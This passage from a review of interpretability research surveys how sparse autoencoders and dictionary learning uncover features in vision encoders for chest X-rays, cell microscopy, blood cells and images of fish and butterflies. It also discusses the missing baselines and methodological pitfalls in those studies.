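In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 49,152 features on Rad-DINO, an encoder for chest X-rays, using about 240,000 X-rays. They found features for a sideways curve of the spine, cloudy areas in both lungs, fluid around one lung, and pacemakers. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* also reports medical-device features in MAIRA-2, a model that writes radiology reports.

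Abdulaal and colleagues used a language model to name each feature from the radiologists' reports for the X-rays that activate it most. A name can therefore be wrong if two findings often occur together. People with pacemakers often have enlarged hearts, so a feature that responds to heart size could be named "pacemaker". To check this, they trained an image generator on Rad-DINO's embeddings and edited two features, one for pacemakers and one for enlarged hearts. Each edit added or removed the named finding in the generated X-ray. This supports those two names, although, as with generated tissue, the generator may also add things that usually accompany a finding.

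They also used the features to write reports, with a language model turning the names of the features active in a new X-ray into text. Averaged over 14 common findings, the reports had an F1 of 34.3 percent. Copying the report of the most similar X-ray in the training set gave 25.5 percent, and the best specialised system, MAIRA-2, reached 41.6 percent. The features evidently carry useful information about disease, which the CT and MRI study didn't test.

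Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025), in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, studied masked autoencoders trained on fluorescence microscope images of cells, which even experts find hard to read. Many of the images show cells in which researchers had switched off or weakened a gene, which can subtly change a cell's shape. Donhauser and colleagues measured each feature's selectivity, which is how often it is active on images with a given label minus how often it is active on the others. Of the 8,192 features, 455 had a selectivity above 0.2 for a particular cell type, and 141 did for a particular weakened gene.

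One feature responds to damage to the proteins that hold neighbouring cells together. Donhauser and colleagues mapped it over five images in which an expert had identified 31 cells that seemed unaffected. As expected for unaffected cells, 27 of the 31 matched the feature's direction poorly. The sample is small, but it suggests that the feature distinguishes individual cells within an image, although its dictionary was trained on one averaged vector per image.

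Pathologists found that a masked autoencoder's attention maps on tissue images were random and noisy. But the microscopy features suggest that an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels can have interpretable directions even if its attention is hard to read.

### Features that experts don't recognise

The best examples from a dictionary can make the rest look better than they are. Dasdelen and colleagues picked the 50 features most typical of each of two leukaemia subtypes compared with the other, then asked experts whether each feature showed something characteristic of the disease. The experts recognised 32 of the 50 features for one subtype but only 10 of the 50 for the other.

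The study can't show whether the other 58 features reflect something real that experts don't yet use or differences between the patients unrelated to the subtype, such as staining. In a separate check, an expert reviewed 50 features with high average activation and confirmed that the dictionary captured relevant properties of cells, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 50 were meaningful.

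In the microscopy study, 77 features had a selectivity above 0.2 for a particular batch of experiments. Small changes in laboratory conditions can make cells look slightly different from batch to batch, and a domain model can learn these differences as easily as it learns biology. Counting every selective feature as a concept would give the domain model credit for learning batch differences.

### The missing comparisons

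DINOv2 is a ready natural-image baseline for blood cells and X-rays, since its mid-sized version produces 768-dimensional vectors, as do DinoBloom-B and Rad-DINO. DinoBloom was also trained starting from DINOv2's weights, so its granule features may come from a direction that DINOv2 already had. This is plausible because a linear probe on DINOv2 separates many types of blood cell. Training the same SAE on DINOv2's vectors for the same 41,906 images would test it.

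For X-rays, Abdulaal and colleagues' method could compare encoders without an agreed measure of monosemanticity. One would replace Rad-DINO with DINOv2, train a new SAE, name its features in the same way and score the resulting reports. If DINOv2's reports were as good as Rad-DINO's for pacemakers but worse for cloudy lungs, that would suggest that pretraining on photographs is enough for hard-edged objects, while faint signs of disease need specialised training.

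Models are harder to compare on microscopy images, which have six colour channels, each for a different stain, because an encoder trained on photographs expects three. Researchers would have to combine channels or process them separately, and either choice could lose information. A low score for the natural-image model might then be due more to this conversion than to the model's concepts.

Donhauser and colleagues also compared the learned features with 964 measurements of cell size, shape and texture that experts designed by hand for the program CellProfiler. The most selective measurement for each weakened gene was about as selective as the best learned feature. Where one set had a highly selective feature for a gene, the other usually did too (a correlation of 0.71). So domain pretraining isn't the only way to get features that respond to these changes. But the hand-designed measurements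 contain a lot of expert knowledge that an encoder trained on photographs lacks.

These studies also show that feature counts depend heavily on the method. Dasdelen and colleagues counted features whose average activation passed a fixed threshold, and found 85 in layer 2 of DinoBloom-B, 1,253 in layer 7, 2,936 in layer 11 and 15,161 in the last layer. Some of this increase may come from larger embeddings in later layers. Differences in embedding size could also distort a comparison of two encoders by this count.

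The choice of dictionary algorithm made an even bigger difference for microscopy. A TopK SAE had 7,640 dead features out of 8,192, while the method Donhauser and colleagues used had only 55. Their method selects features over 20 rounds. Each round picks the five directions that best match what remains of the embedding, fits their strengths, and subtracts the result. Removing the strongest directions gives weaker ones a chance of being selected in later rounds.

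Much of the variation that dictionaries favour in microscope images is of no interest, such as the stages of normal cell division. Donhauser and colleagues therefore added a rescaling step. They measured how the embeddings of untreated cells vary and rescaled all embeddings so that these cells vary equally in every direction. This makes differences caused by switching off a gene stand out more. Classifiers for the affected genes did clearly better on reconstructions from rescaled embeddings than on those made without rescaling. In pathology, rescaling by tiles of normal tissue might similarly help an SAE find the faint direction of a rare cell type, such as plasma cells, in a natural-image model.

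### Fish and butterflies: specialist features from web images

Beattie and colleagues instead used a natural-image model, the large web-trained DINOv3, in their biological experiments. They trained an SAE on its vectors for 56,300 pictures of fish. They then used 4,600 other pictures, in which people had outlined ten body parts, such as the head, eye and dorsal fin. For each part, they looked for the single SAE feature that best predicted which squares of the image showed it.

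The best features had a mean average precision of 0.543, and seven of the ten parts had a feature that reached at least 0.3. An encoder with no pretraining aimed at fish can therefore have single features for much of their anatomy. Parts that cover more of the image scored higher, partly because a feature that fires at random has an average precision equal to the share of squares that show the part. Beattie and colleagues also point out that rare structures probably need more data or better dictionary methods, which matches the experience with rare cells.

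Heads and fins are everyday concepts, and web images include plenty of fish. The butterfly experiment is a harder test. In the genus *Heliconius*, different species have evolved almost identical wings, and specialists tell them apart by small details. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 butterfly images and, for three pairs of lookalikes, ranked the features by how well each separated the two:

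$$\text{selectivity}=2\left|\text{AUC}-0.5\right|$$

This measure is 1 if the feature is always stronger in one butterfly than in the other and 0 if it doesn't distinguish them. It differs from Donhauser and colleagues' selectivity. In all three pairs, the top feature matched a trait that specialists already use: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of its rays, and the position of a red patch on the forewing. Of the five highest-ranked features for each pair, 60 to 100 percent matched known traits. One of the top images for a feature showed a butterfly with the wrong species label.

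This is fairly good evidence that a natural-image model can have features for concepts that few people outside a field could name. But the only judge was a specialist co-author who knew what the method was supposed to find, and the study had no untrained encoder for comparison. Layer 22 separated the lookalikes better than layer 24, the last one, so searching only the last layer would have underestimated the encoder.

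The butterflies are still much closer to DINOv3's training images than stained tissue is. Their distinguishing traits are patches of colour and pattern in ordinary photographs, whereas a plasma cell occupies a tiny part of a tile and differs from its neighbours mainly in the texture and position of its nucleus. Beattie and colleagues also did not test an encoder pretrained on animals and plants, so a specialised model might have more of these features, or cleaner ones. BioCLIP, which was trained on images of organisms, would be an obvious candidate, but it learned by matching images with text, as Perception Encoder did. If it scored below DINOv3, the training objective could again be the reason.
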